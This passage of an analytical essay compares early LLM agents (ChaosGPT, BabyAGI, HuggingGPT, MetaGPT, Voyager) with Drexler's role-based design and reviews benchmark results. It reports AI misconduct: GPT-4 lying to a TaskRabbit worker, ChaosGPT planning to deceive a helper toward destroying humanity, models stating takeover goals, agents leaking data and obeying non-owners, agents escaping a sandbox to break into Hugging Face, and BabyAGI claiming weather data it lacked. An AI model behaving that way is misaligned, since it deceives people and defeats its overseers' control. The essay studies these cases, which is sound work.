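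The disposition also depended heavily on context. The model that played ChaosGPT had presumably been through similar training, but it went along with the role. The Decoder reported that this model was GPT-3.5, while a poster in the forum thread thought it was mostly GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 helpers. If The Decoder was right, the same model acted as both the destructive agent and the peaceful one within one run, and the difference came from their prompts. The main model was playing a character in a format that required thoughts and plans. Its early steps, such as a Google search for famous bombs, were harmless in themselves and would not normally trigger a refusal.

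*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) described the project as having bypassed GPT-4's safety filters. That may overstate what happened, since the one recorded attempt to talk a model out of its refusal failed.

Compliance also comes from training. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an essay from the same month, raised alarm about ChaosGPT, but in a later note its author called following instructions as intended the biggest advantage of language-model agents. The essay argues that an agent that does what people mean is easier to correct than one with its own idea of the good. The drawback, as ChaosGPT shows, is that such an agent serves whoever writes its instructions.

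Training can also make a model resist a badly chosen goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to suppose that its goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model declined to pursue the goal at all costs and gave moral reasons, such as saving lives and preventing suffering. This was a single conversation about a hypothetical case, and it does not show what the model would do late in a long run with tools.

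A model can also state harmful goals that no user supplied. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked models that had been further trained on trivia or code what they would do if no one controlled them. The answers included creating chaos, accumulating personal power and taking over the world, which are close to the goals on ChaosGPT's form. This is better evidence against the model claim than anything ChaosGPT did, but it is still far from decisive. The questions invited dramatic answers, and stating a goal is different from working toward it over many steps.

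Language models can also produce this kind of talk without any special training. A poster in the forum thread noticed that ChaosGPT made the classic mistakes of a film villain, and suggested that this was because the training text contains so many of them. Drexler had given a similar warning about AI characters. Nautilus' *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse* recounts another case in which a user prompted such talk. In September 2026, an X user asked xAI's chatbot Grok whether AIs were going to kill everyone, and it replied that they were not. When the user told it to argue against its own answer and be "super harsh", it described burning cities for spare atoms.

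### Harmless, but within a week

People quickly drew two conclusions from ChaosGPT. The reassuring one was that the system had been harmless and had needed a person to supply the malicious goal. A poster on the forum compared it to a troll bot rather than a hacker, and argued that it had no advantage over an ordinary criminal in breaking into protected systems. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wrote that AutoGPT had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its successors, since the program had been out for weeks and little had come of it.

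The other conclusion was that a person had supplied the malice within six days. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* connected this to the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each do something, it takes only one of them for it to happen. If *N* people can each run an agent, and each independently has a chance *q* of giving it a destructive goal, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If AutoGPT had only as many users as it had GitHub stars in mid-April, about 44,000, and *q* were one in ten thousand, that chance would be about 99 per cent.

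The two conclusions are compatible, and together they suggest that people supply the goals of wrapped agents and that some people will choose terrible ones. Futurism made a similar point when it found the human motives behind the experiment more worrying than its results. The user may only have wanted to entertain, but the program would have received the same goals either way.

ChaosGPT bears most directly on the design claim, because it is a very clear example of agency that somebody chose to add from outside. Even if a company decides to sell only bounded services, a stranger can still wrap its model in a loop. "Do not build agents" therefore could not serve as a safety policy by itself, and some people welcomed the episode for making this obvious while agents were weak. Drexler had expected this, and within days of his essay a user had supplied the bad encouragement he imagined in its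 footnote.

A policy could still limit access to the model. One poster on the forum called for ChaosGPT to be shut down immediately, and another replied that it was only a copy of AutoGPT, which anyone could run on a laptop. That was true of the program, but the model it used ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have closed the user's account. No company can cut off access this way when people download a model and run it themselves.

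ChaosGPT tells us less about the other claims. It did not test the half of the design claim about bounded roles doing the same work. It also did not test the demand claim, which concerns commercial incentives, because the user wanted a spectacle. It gives the control claim a little support, because viewers could read the plan to deceive the helper before the attempt. But reading a plan protects people only if someone can stop it and wants to, and this user had switched off the approval step. The text also may not reflect how the model reached its choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that researchers still do not know whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal process.

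### Why the failure proves little

ChaosGPT failed because it was incompetent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists what it lacked, including the ability to form long-term plans, hack computers, and survive and spread. AutoGPT had similar trouble with market research, so the harmful goal did not cause the failure. If the model had recognised the goal as monstrous and refused at every step, there would have been reason for some optimism about more capable models with the same training. Incompetence protects people only until someone builds a better agent. The April essay called ChaosGPT "too stupid to get very far" but said that every improvement to the models or the wrappers would make it smarter.

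The goal was also absurdly large. Because errors compound, an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right completes a thousand-step plan about 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-step plan almost never. Any plan to destroy humanity would presumably be at least that long. An agent could therefore fail at it and still be able to do real damage with a smaller task, such as defrauding one person.

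Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, tested whether the model could make money, set up copies of itself and keep itself running. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that it was ineffective at this. The testers called their experiments preliminary. They could not train the model further for the task, and they did not have the final version. Even so, this deliberate test is better evidence of what a model of early 2023 could do than the 25-minute ChaosGPT video.

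In one incident from that test, GPT-4 had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. One of the most capable models of the day could deceive a person, so ChaosGPT's failure to deceive its helper in the YouTube run is weak evidence that such models couldn't.

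Later agents had more means to do harm. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had lasting memory, email accounts and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble. The agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who were not their owners and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. The study reports eleven selected cases, so it shows that these things can happen but not how often.

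The idea that an agent does harm only when a person gives it a harmful goal has held up less well. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests got out of their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*. Some appeared to recognise that their actions were unauthorised, but continued because they expected the actions to help with their task. People had still set the task, which fits the model claim. But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their assigned goals, unlike ChaosGPT's, would not have alarmed a reader.

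## BabyAGI, HuggingGPT and MetaGPT: agents made of separate roles

AutoGPT used a single prompt for planning, self-criticism and choosing the next command. Other developers in 2023 split such jobs among separate model calls, as the design claim recommends. BabyAGI, HuggingGPT and MetaGPT did this in quite different ways, and none fully matched what Drexler had in mind.

### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, described his agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023, two days before AutoGPT's release. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima had seen people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company. After building a prototype, he decided it would work better as an agent for carrying out tasks. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI. Nakajima published a cut-down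 version that had 105 lines of code and ran on GPT-3.5 by default, according to a copy of its introductory page, *babyagi*.

The program keeps a list of tasks and repeats one cycle. It takes the first task off the list, sends it to the model along with the objective, and stores the answer in a database. A second call gives the model the objective, the answer and the tasks still waiting, and asks for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones. A third call asks the model to put the whole list in order with the objective in mind. Each call has a narrow job, and only the objective, the list and the stored answers persist between calls.

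LangChain's developers rebuilt BabyAGI using their open-source library for linking model calls. Their *BabyAGI User Guide* shows a short run in which the objective was to write a report on that day's weather in San Francisco.

In the first round, the only task was to make a to-do list. The model returned four steps, ending with publishing the report. The creation and ranking calls turned these into five tasks: gather data on the temperature range, collect data on rain, write the report, check the current weather, and publish. The order was already a little odd, because writing the report came before checking the weather.

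In the second round, the program worked on the temperature task. The model had no access to weather data, but it replied that it had gathered some and gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The creation call then added five more tasks, including researching historical weather patterns and looking for weather warnings. Nine tasks were now waiting, and publishing the report was still last.

A third round produced a different forecast, of 60 to 70 degrees. The model did not stick to its earlier answer because the wrapper's code gave later calls only the names of the finished tasks, not their saved results. The developers had capped the run at three rounds, and it ended without a report.

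Each of the first two rounds finished one task and added five, so the list grew by four each time. At that rate, 41 tasks would be waiting after ten rounds. The list could shrink only if rounds added fewer than one new task on average, which the prompts made less likely. BabyAGI prompted the model for new tasks every round, and its ranking prompt included the line "Do not remove any tasks." BabyAGI also had no equivalent of AutoGPT's command for declaring the job complete.

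Missing tools explain some of the poor results. Nakajima's original program did not act on its answers either, as Kahn noted, although other developers soon connected versions of it to the internet. According to Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, the general-purpose agents of the time could do little beyond making lists, and BabyAGI needed a lot of handholding to produce working code. Lost results and a list that only grows are faults in the wrapper, and a programmer could fix both in an afternoon. The model was also at fault, because a better one would have replied that it had no weather data.

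Nakajima has since archived the program. In the notes to his newer package, *BabyAGI*, he concludes that the best way to build a general agent is "to build the simplest thing that can build itself." The package stores small pieces of code in a database, and a model writes more as it needs them. Nakajima warns that it is experimental and unfit for production. Still, after trying to expand a design with hand-written roles, he moved towards letting the model work out the structure, as Ngo would have predicted.

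### HuggingGPT and the market of specialists

HuggingGPT is the closest of these systems to Drexler's 2019 picture of many narrow services. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models then handled only text, while the Hugging Face site offered specialised models for images, speech and much else. Each of these models comes with a written description, which a language model can read to decide which one to use.

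HuggingGPT works in four stages. A user might supply a photograph and ask for a new picture of someone else in the same pose, with a spoken description. In the planning stage, the language model breaks the request into subtasks from a fixed menu and marks which ones depend on others. For example, the program must detect the pose before it can draw the new picture. For a request like this one, HuggingGPT planned six subtasks. In the selection stage, ordinary code finds the most downloaded specialist models for each subtask, and the language model picks one from their descriptions. In the third stage, the program runs the chosen models, in parallel where it can, and passes each output to the subtasks that need it. In the last stage, the language model writes a reply summarising the plan, the models used and the results.

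Shen and colleagues asked human experts to rate HuggingGPT on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, it resolved 63 per cent of them. The experts judged 78 per cent of its plans and 84 per cent of its model choices to be reasonable. If the two kinds of error are independent, both stages would go right about 66 per cent of the time. That is close to the share of requests resolved, so most failures may have come from planning and model selection.

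The study also kept the wrapper fixed and changed the model, which is the comparison needed to separate the capability explanation from the wrapper explanation. With the open models Vicuna and Alpaca, success on the same requests fell to 16 and 7 per cent. In a separate test, experts wrote correct plans for 46 complex requests. GPT-4's plans matched theirs on 41 per cent of the requests that needed a simple sequence of subtasks and 58 per cent of those with branching dependencies, while GPT-3.5's matched on 18 and 21 per cent. So a better model greatly improved planning on this small scale, with no new code. The test used a small sample and checked only whether the model named the right kinds of subtask. It included no long runs, so it can't show whether stronger models would have stopped agents like AutoGPT from drifting.

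HuggingGPT behaves like a service in that it takes a request, carries out a plan, replies and stops. But a single general model does all the planning and chooses the specialist models, which are there mainly to do what it could not. Developers have since built image and speech processing into general models, which removes much of the reason for consulting specialists. Ngo had expected this kind of merging.

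### MetaGPT's software company

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines five roles named after jobs in a software firm: Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA Engineer, who tests the code. Each is a prompt with its own goal, constraints and tools. Given a one-line request for a game, the Product Manager writes a requirements document, the Architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, and the Project Manager splits it into coding tasks. The Engineer writes and runs the code, retrying up to three times when a test fails.

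The roles communicate by posting structured documents to a shared pool instead of chatting, and each reads only the documents relevant to its job. Hong and colleagues compared free conversation between models to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more distorted each time someone passes it on.

MetaGPT's developers compared it with other systems on seven tasks from a set of 70 that they had written, including Flappy Bird, Snake and processing an Excel file. They scored the resulting programs from 1, for complete failure, to 4, for a perfect match with the request. AutoGPT scored 1 on every task. ChatDev, whose agents also take software roles and talk in dialogue, averaged 2.1, and MetaGPT averaged 3.9.

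This is a poor result for AutoGPT, but it rests on only seven tasks, which MetaGPT's developers chose and graded themselves. One of the developers runs DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT. The two systems also differ in more than MetaGPT's separate roles. MetaGPT has document templates designed for software and a step that runs the code, while AutoGPT was a general program with no special method for building software.

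Hong and colleagues tested the roles more directly by removing some of them. With only the Engineer, the output scored 1.0 and needed ten manual corrections. With the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager added, it scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The test covered only two tasks. The Engineer was also designed to work in a team, so it may have done worse than a single agent designed to work alone.

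Results on HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming problems, suggest a smaller benefit from the roles. MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent at the first attempt, which Hong and colleagues compare with the 67 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. In an appendix, though, they report that GPT-4 alone averaged between 72 and 81 per cent when they retested it, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from the reply. They also report that running the code and fixing errors added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that step it would have solved about 81.7 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4's best retest. If the model versions were comparable, nearly all of the gain over GPT-4 alone on these problems came from running the code. The problems are small, however, and splitting the work should matter more on a large project.

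The critic was also weaker than Drexler's scheme would need. In early versions of MetaGPT, models reviewed code without running it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues blamed hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, and added the step that runs the code. A critic that uses the same model as the proposer may well miss the same errors, and a failed test is harder to overlook than a flaw in a plan.

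DeepWisdom also built AgentStore, a marketplace where agents list priced services that both people and other agents can buy. This is very close to Drexler's 2019 definition of a service.

### Comparison with Drexler's design

Unlike Drexler's role architecture, these systems don't have people choose among plans or review the work as it proceeds. In *Role Architectures*, he aimed to limit the stakes of any single proposal or action, so that a model that is usually right but occasionally badly wrong could still do useful work. He accepted persistent memory for narrow tasks, such as an engineering model adding designs to a shared library, but wanted people to be able to audit the stored information.

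| | Who chooses among plans | Human review | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's role architecture | People, helped by model critics | Before the plan starts and as results come in | Narrow stores that people can audit |
| BabyAGI | Nobody compares plans; a model call ranks tasks | None after the user sets the objective | Objective, task list and results, for as long as the loop runs |
| HuggingGPT | A model writes one plan and picks the specialists | The user sees the plan with the final answer | The chat history |
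| MetaGPT | Each role writes one version and the next builds on it | People can watch and stop the run | The project's documents; one experimental version also carries lessons to later projects |

In Drexler's design, people stay in charge by choosing among several plans, but none of the three systems offers them that choice. MetaGPT comes closest to being readable, because a user can open its requirements document and see what it is about to build. But its developers listed the difficulty of interrupting individual agents among its limitations. AutoGPT gave users more chances to intervene, since it normally waited for them to approve each command. Dividing work among roles and involving people are therefore separate design choices.

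### One agent in several roles

A system with several roles can still be a single agent with a standing goal, and BabyAGI is the clearest example. The same model fills all three of its roles, and every prompt contains the objective. As in AutoGPT, the wrapper makes the system persistent, here by feeding the result of one call into the next. If someone had given BabyAGI ChaosGPT's goals, the execution call would have received one small task at a time, and the task list would have filled with steps toward those goals.

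This is also true of companies, which can pursue profit for decades although every employee has a narrow job and most leave within a few years. Whether a system has a lasting goal depends on whether anything carries the goal from step to step and whether something outside the loop decides when to stop. By that standard, HuggingGPT is not a persistent agent, because it stops once it has replied. MetaGPT keeps a goal for the length of a project. Its experimental memory, in which each role uses earlier projects to revise its own instructions before a new one, would make it more persistent.

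Drexler's answer is that people make the choices, which does distinguish his design from BabyAGI. However, the difference is easy to remove. If a model chooses between plans and the output of one plan prompts the next, the same roles become a unified agent, as Ngo had warned about companies that cut out the executive. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* described unitary agents as "opaque". A unified agent with readable documents would be easier to inspect, but it would still be an agent.

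### Several roles against a single loop

Drexler's case for roles rested more on transparency and safety than on performance. In *Role Architectures*, he imagined a reader asking why anyone should split up a task that one intelligent model could do alone. He replied that if one model can fill every role, and even help design the roles, there is little reason to give up the transparency and safety that roles provide. By this argument, roles need only perform about as well as a single loop, though firms have a reason to drop them if they perform much worse.

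The evidence since 2025 is thin, and some of it goes against splitting an agent into roles. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several pieces of information, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Comparisons that don't fix the token budget can make multi-agent systems look better than they are, because these systems may be doing more computation.

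The study offers a theoretical reason, which comes from information theory. Suppose one call reads the evidence *X* and writes notes *Y*, and another call reads only the notes and writes the answer *Z*. The data processing inequality then states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer can't contain more information about the evidence than the notes did, so every handover is a chance to lose something. BabyAGI's missing forecast is an extreme case, since the wrapper passed on the name of the task and threw away the answer.

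The inequality limits how much information can get through, but it doesn't show that a model uses that information well. A model given all the information may be distracted, so Hong and colleagues gave each MetaGPT role only the relevant documents. The advantage of a single agent should also shrink as tasks get longer. Once a project no longer fits into the context window, the agent has to write notes for itself, and those notes lose information too. The study tested reasoning questions, whereas Drexler recommended roles for projects like building a factory.

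*Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a controller that could either answer a question itself or consult o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. When the researchers encouraged it to consult o3, the pair beat o3 alone on three of four datasets. On the fourth, a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the pair matched o3's results with a better trade-off between performance and cost. The researchers attributed the gains to the way the controller learned to rephrase questions for o3.

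That result supports dividing work, but the setup is quite different from giving one model several job titles. The two models differ greatly in size and price, and the small one learned its role through training rather than from a written description. The controller is a modest example of the learned division of labour that Ngo had favoured over hand-designed roles. The design claim would get more support from a test in which hand-written roles, with a human choosing between plans, matched a single loop on a large project. The coding agents that later succeeded mostly relied on a single loop.

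## Voyager: a wrapped model that made steady progress in Minecraft

In May 2023, about two months after AutoGPT's release, researchers at NVIDIA and four American universities published Voyager, a wrapped agent that plays Minecraft. It ran mainly on GPT-4 and kept making progress, while AutoGPT tended to get stuck in loops. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also tests an AutoGPT-style agent in the same game on the same model. This comes close to the comparison that the wrapper explanation needs, in which the model stays the same and the code around it is better.

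Minecraft players explore a landscape made of blocks, collect materials and craft them into tools and other items. The game sets no final goal, but better tools let players mine more materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe or better. In NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, Jim Fan, who advised the Voyager project, called the game the "perfect primordial soup" for research on open-ended agents.

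### How the system works

Like MetaGPT, Voyager divides the work among model calls with different prompts. One of these, the proposer, suggests the next task. Its prompt sets a standing aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and lists the character's belongings and surroundings and the tasks completed and failed so far. It also includes an instruction to choose something new that is not too hard. If the character has nothing, a sensible first task is to get a wood log.

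A second call to GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task, and the wrapper runs the program in the game. If it fails, the next prompt includes the error message and the game's feedback on what went wrong. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. After receiving an error message that there was no such item, it rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

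A critic, also GPT-4, then checks the character's state to judge whether the task is complete. If the task was to craft a wooden pickaxe and the character has planks and sticks but no pickaxe, the critic returns a failure and an explanation of what to do with the materials. GPT-4 gets up to four attempts at a program. After that, the wrapper records the task as failed and prompts the proposer for another, which can be the same task again later.

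When the critic approves a program, the wrapper saves it in what Wang and colleagues call the skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and the wrapper files it under the embedding of that description. For each new task, the wrapper finds the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt, so new programs can call old ones. In a check of 309 searches, the five included the right program 96.5 per cent of the time.

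Voyager's memory avoids two of AutoGPT's problems. AutoGPT stored plans alongside real events, but Voyager saves a program only after it has run and the critic has checked the result. The proposer's prompt also always includes the lists of completed and failed tasks, so finished work does not drop out of it as PumpGPT's file did.

### Results against the AutoGPT-style agent

No existing language-model agent could play Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three methods to the game. ReAct has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds written reflection on its mistakes. In the third, an AutoGPT-style agent, GPT-4 split the goal into subgoals and wrote a program for each one, with access to error messages and reports from the game. The agent counted a subgoal as done if its program ran without an error. All three had the goal of exploring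 the world and getting as many items as possible.

Each method had three runs of 160 prompting rounds. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, and the AutoGPT-style agent collected 11, 22 and 25. Reflexion collected five in every run, and ReAct between two and four. Three runs are few, but Voyager's worst run more than doubled the AutoGPT-style agent's best. The preprint reports that Voyager collected 3.3 times as many items overall, and the journal version of *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.1 times as many.

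The table shows the average number of rounds each system needed to reach each level of tool.

| System | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT-style agent | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The AutoGPT averages may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that AutoGPT made iron tools in all three runs, but their list of items from its first run contains no tools. They also give the average for iron tools as 135 ± 103 rounds. If 103 is a standard deviation, three runs that all made iron tools within 160 rounds could not have produced it. The first run probably continued past the 160-round limit and made its tools much later. In that case, the project's claim that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster depends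 heavily on one slow run, and the item counts are the better measure.

The researchers then tested whether the library was useful elsewhere. They put the character, with no belongings, in a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks: to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each system had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds.

Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, averaging about 20 rounds. Without its library, it succeeded in eleven and averaged 26 to 36 rounds, depending on the task. The AutoGPT-style agent failed every time. With Voyager's library, it succeeded in four of twelve attempts.

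### What made the difference

The transfer test shows the cause most clearly, because GPT-4 split the task into subgoals for both Voyager and the AutoGPT-style agent. With Voyager's library also removed, the main remaining difference was its critic, and Voyager succeeded in eleven trials while the AutoGPT-style agent succeeded in none. A program can look for gold, find none, and still run without an error. The AutoGPT-style agent would then try to craft a golden sword without gold, while Voyager's critic would notice that the gold was missing.

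Removing parts of Voyager in the exploration test led to the same conclusion. Without the critic, it found 73 per cent fewer items. When the researchers replaced the proposer with a random choice among 101 items that Voyager had collected before, the count fell by 93 per cent, because many tasks are impossible until the character has the right tools. Without the library, Voyager started well and then levelled off. A list of tasks written by people also did worse than the proposer, but its ten tasks were steps toward mining a diamond, so it was a poor guide to exploring.

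A critic alone is not enough. Reflexion had the same critic as Voyager but found only five items per run, probably because nothing divided the vague goal of exploring into tasks small enough to attempt and check.

These results favour the wrapper explanation, since better code around the same model made a large difference. But Voyager also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did, with GPT-4 proposing tasks and checking results in both cases. By that ratio, Voyager with GPT-3.5 would have found about 11 items, fewer than the AutoGPT-style agent's average of 19 with GPT-4. The better wrapper did not make up for the weaker model, which supports the capability explanation too. Many of AutoGPT's users probably had both problems, a crude wrapper and GPT-3.5.

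Voyager is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of the missing-agency explanation, in which the model cannot judge its own progress. GPT-4 judged progress well when the wrapper prompted it with a narrow question and the relevant facts. Voyager could drop a failing approach partly because ordinary code limited each task to four attempts. These results are still consistent with a weaker form of the explanation, in which language models have these abilities but do not reliably use them unless something outside prompts them to.

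The design claim also gains some support, because bounded roles did much better than the AutoGPT-style loop. People could fill some of these roles too. Voyager could not see the game, so it was bad at judging buildings, but when people took over as critic or proposer, it built a house and a Nether Portal, a gateway to another part of the game. This arrangement is nearer to Drexler's design than the main experiment, where Voyager ran without people.

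### How Minecraft helped

Success in Minecraft is unusually easy to check. The inventory shows whether the character has a pickaxe, and the game's messages can be as specific as "I need: 7 more iron ingots". The researchers had added many of these messages to the control code. They also told the proposer to avoid building, placing, planting and trading tasks, because the character's state would not reliably show whether these had worked. Even so, the critic made mistakes, such as failing to recognise string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

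AutoGPT's market research had no such check. A file listing five pumps with invented weights looks like one with correct weights, and the only way to tell them apart is to look up the weights again. A critic in AutoGPT could have detected a missing file or an empty column, but it would have had trouble detecting a false number.

Voyager also had a lot of help controlling its character. Mineflayer, an existing library for controlling Minecraft characters, found paths and handled basic actions. On top of it, the researchers wrote functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting, so a single line of GPT-4's code could find and dig up eight blocks of stone. This left GPT-4 with few decisions, each of which it could make in words. GPT-4 had also learned a good deal about Minecraft from its training text, although it sometimes proposed copper swords, which the game lacks, or tried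 to burn cobblestone as fuel.

Mistakes also did little lasting harm. If the character died, the wrapper revived it nearby with its belongings intact, and if a task failed, Voyager moved on after at most four attempts. The compounding-error formula *p*ⁿ therefore hardly applies to this exploration. It applies better to diamond tools, which depend on a long series of earlier successes, and Voyager got those in only one run out of three. Exploration also has no end point, so Voyager never had to judge whether the whole job was complete, which AutoGPT did badly.

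Finally, the AutoGPT-style agent was the researchers' own version, with rules that the original program did not have. According to slides from a course at UT Austin (2023), by one of Voyager's developers, the version they compared dates from 16 April, when AutoGPT was less than three weeks old. The comparison therefore tests AutoGPT's general method in a game it was not designed for, and is weaker evidence of how good the program itself could have become.

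MineDojo's page for Voyager quotes Wired's suggestion that the technology "could automate many workplace tasks". Voyager is good evidence for that only in work where, as in Minecraft, mistakes do little harm and results can be checked quickly and reliably. Programming comes closest, since a programmer can run the code and see whether the tests pass.

### A system that improves while its model stays the same

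Voyager never changed GPT-4's parameters. According to The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*, Fan described its method as a new kind of training that consists of running code, with the collection of saved programs as the trained model. The idea is older. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes Soar, an AI system from the 1980s that chose its actions by applying stored rules and could write new rules for itself. The paper compares this to Soar updating its own source code.

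Each call to GPT-4 is episodic, but Voyager as a whole is not, because its library lets a program written for the hundredth task call one saved after the twentieth. The view that AI models are services still holds for GPT-4 itself, which learns nothing and carries no goals from one call to the next. Even so, thorough testing of GPT-4 would not show what Voyager could do after a month of play, because part of Voyager's ability would lie in programs written after the test.

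AutoGPT and BabyAGI also kept information between calls, but their notes often made later steps worse. Voyager's library improved with use, and the gains carried over to a new world and to a different agent. Developers who want to limit what such a system can do have to monitor its saved programs as well as its model.

Voyager's library consists of ordinary code with English descriptions, which people can read, test, copy or delete, whereas nobody can easily read what a model has learned from its parameters. The library therefore meets Drexler's condition that people can audit what a system stores. This supports the control claim, although in the experiment only GPT-4 decided what went into the library.

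One of the sample programs in the study shows why a person might want to inspect the code. The program turns wooden logs into planks, and if the character has no logs, it mines one first. It does not check the inventory again after mining, so it cannot identify the new log or choose the matching planks. The critic presumably approved the program after a run in which the character already had logs. Any later program that calls it inherits the fault, which in a less forgiving setting than Minecraft could do damage long after the program was approved.

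Drexler's stricter safeguard, resetting a component after each task, would wipe the library if developers applied it to the whole of Voyager. The transfer test gives a rough idea of the effect. Voyager without its library still succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts, but the library cut the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half, depending on the task. A cautious developer might accept that loss for short jobs. In the longer exploration runs, Voyager without a library levelled off and never made a diamond tool, so the incentive to let a system keep what it has learned probably grows with the length of the work.

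## Measured performance of GPT-4 agents on long tasks in 2023

Voyager had quick, reliable checks on its work, and its mistakes did little harm. Between June and December 2023, four groups of researchers tested GPT-4 agents on work closer to what AutoGPT's users had wanted, such as shopping, using websites, looking things up and setting up software. They fixed the tasks in advance and counted successes. The tasks were long only by the standards of the time, since people finished most of the ones they were timed on in minutes.

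### AutoGPT with different models

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested different models in AutoGPT's loop, using two simulated settings. WebShop is an imitation online store with more than a million products copied from Amazon. The agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a given size for under $160. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all match. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop.

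Earlier researchers had trained small specialist models for both settings to imitate expert demonstrations. Yang and colleagues ran these models alone for comparison. They also added the small model's suggested action to AutoGPT's prompt at each step and told the larger model to use its own judgement. The table shows how often each combination succeeded on 50 shopping requests and 134 household games.

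| System | Shopping | Shopping with adviser | Chores | Chores with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 49% | 51% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | Not reported | 0% | Not reported |
| Small specialist model alone | 23% | – | 31% | – |

The model made a large difference in the household games. With the same loop, GPT-4 succeeded in 65 and GPT-3.5 in ten. The shopping results are less certain because the sample is small. GPT-4 made twelve correct purchases and GPT-3.5 made six, while GPT-4's lead over the specialist was less than one purchase. Vicuna scored zero in the shopping test because it could not write replies in the required format.

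Performance also depended on the wrapper. Agents did poorly when the prompt only described the available tools, and much better when it included one to three examples of their use. Yang and colleagues suspected that more examples would have helped GPT-3.5 and Claude, which struggled with steps the instructions left out, such as how to heat a mug.

GPT-4 was also better at telling when it had finished. GPT-3.5 completed 87 per cent of its household games, apparently meaning that it ended them as if the chore were done, but it succeeded in only 7 per cent. GPT-4 completed 58 per cent and succeeded in 49 per cent. In the store, GPT-4 bought something for only 68 per cent of the requests, but 35 per cent of its purchases were right, compared with 14 per cent of GPT-3.5's. AutoGPT's failure to recognise finished work was the best evidence for the missing-agency explanation, but in these tests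 agents got better at recognising it when the researchers changed only the model.

The advisers helped in the store, where GPT-4's success rose from 24 to 30 per cent with one suggestion per step and to 32 per cent with five. Part of the gain may have come from product pictures, which the adviser could use and GPT-4 could not. In the household games, the adviser often repeated the same useless action until it ran out of steps. GPT-4 rejected about 85 per cent of its suggestions and won four more games than before. GPT-3.5 fell into the same repetition and won six fewer. Drexler's role architectures also separate proposing from choosing, and these results suggest that the arrangement works only if the chooser can recognise bad proposals.

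Yang and colleagues did not test people, but Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), who built the store, had done so in *WebShop*. They trained thirteen crowd workers and treated the best seven as experts, who succeeded on 59.6 per cent of their tasks. GPT-4 with five suggestions succeeded only about half as often, though the comparison is rough because the experts had different requests and saw full web pages with pictures. The experts' failures show that the task was fiddly even for careful people.

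### Working copies of websites

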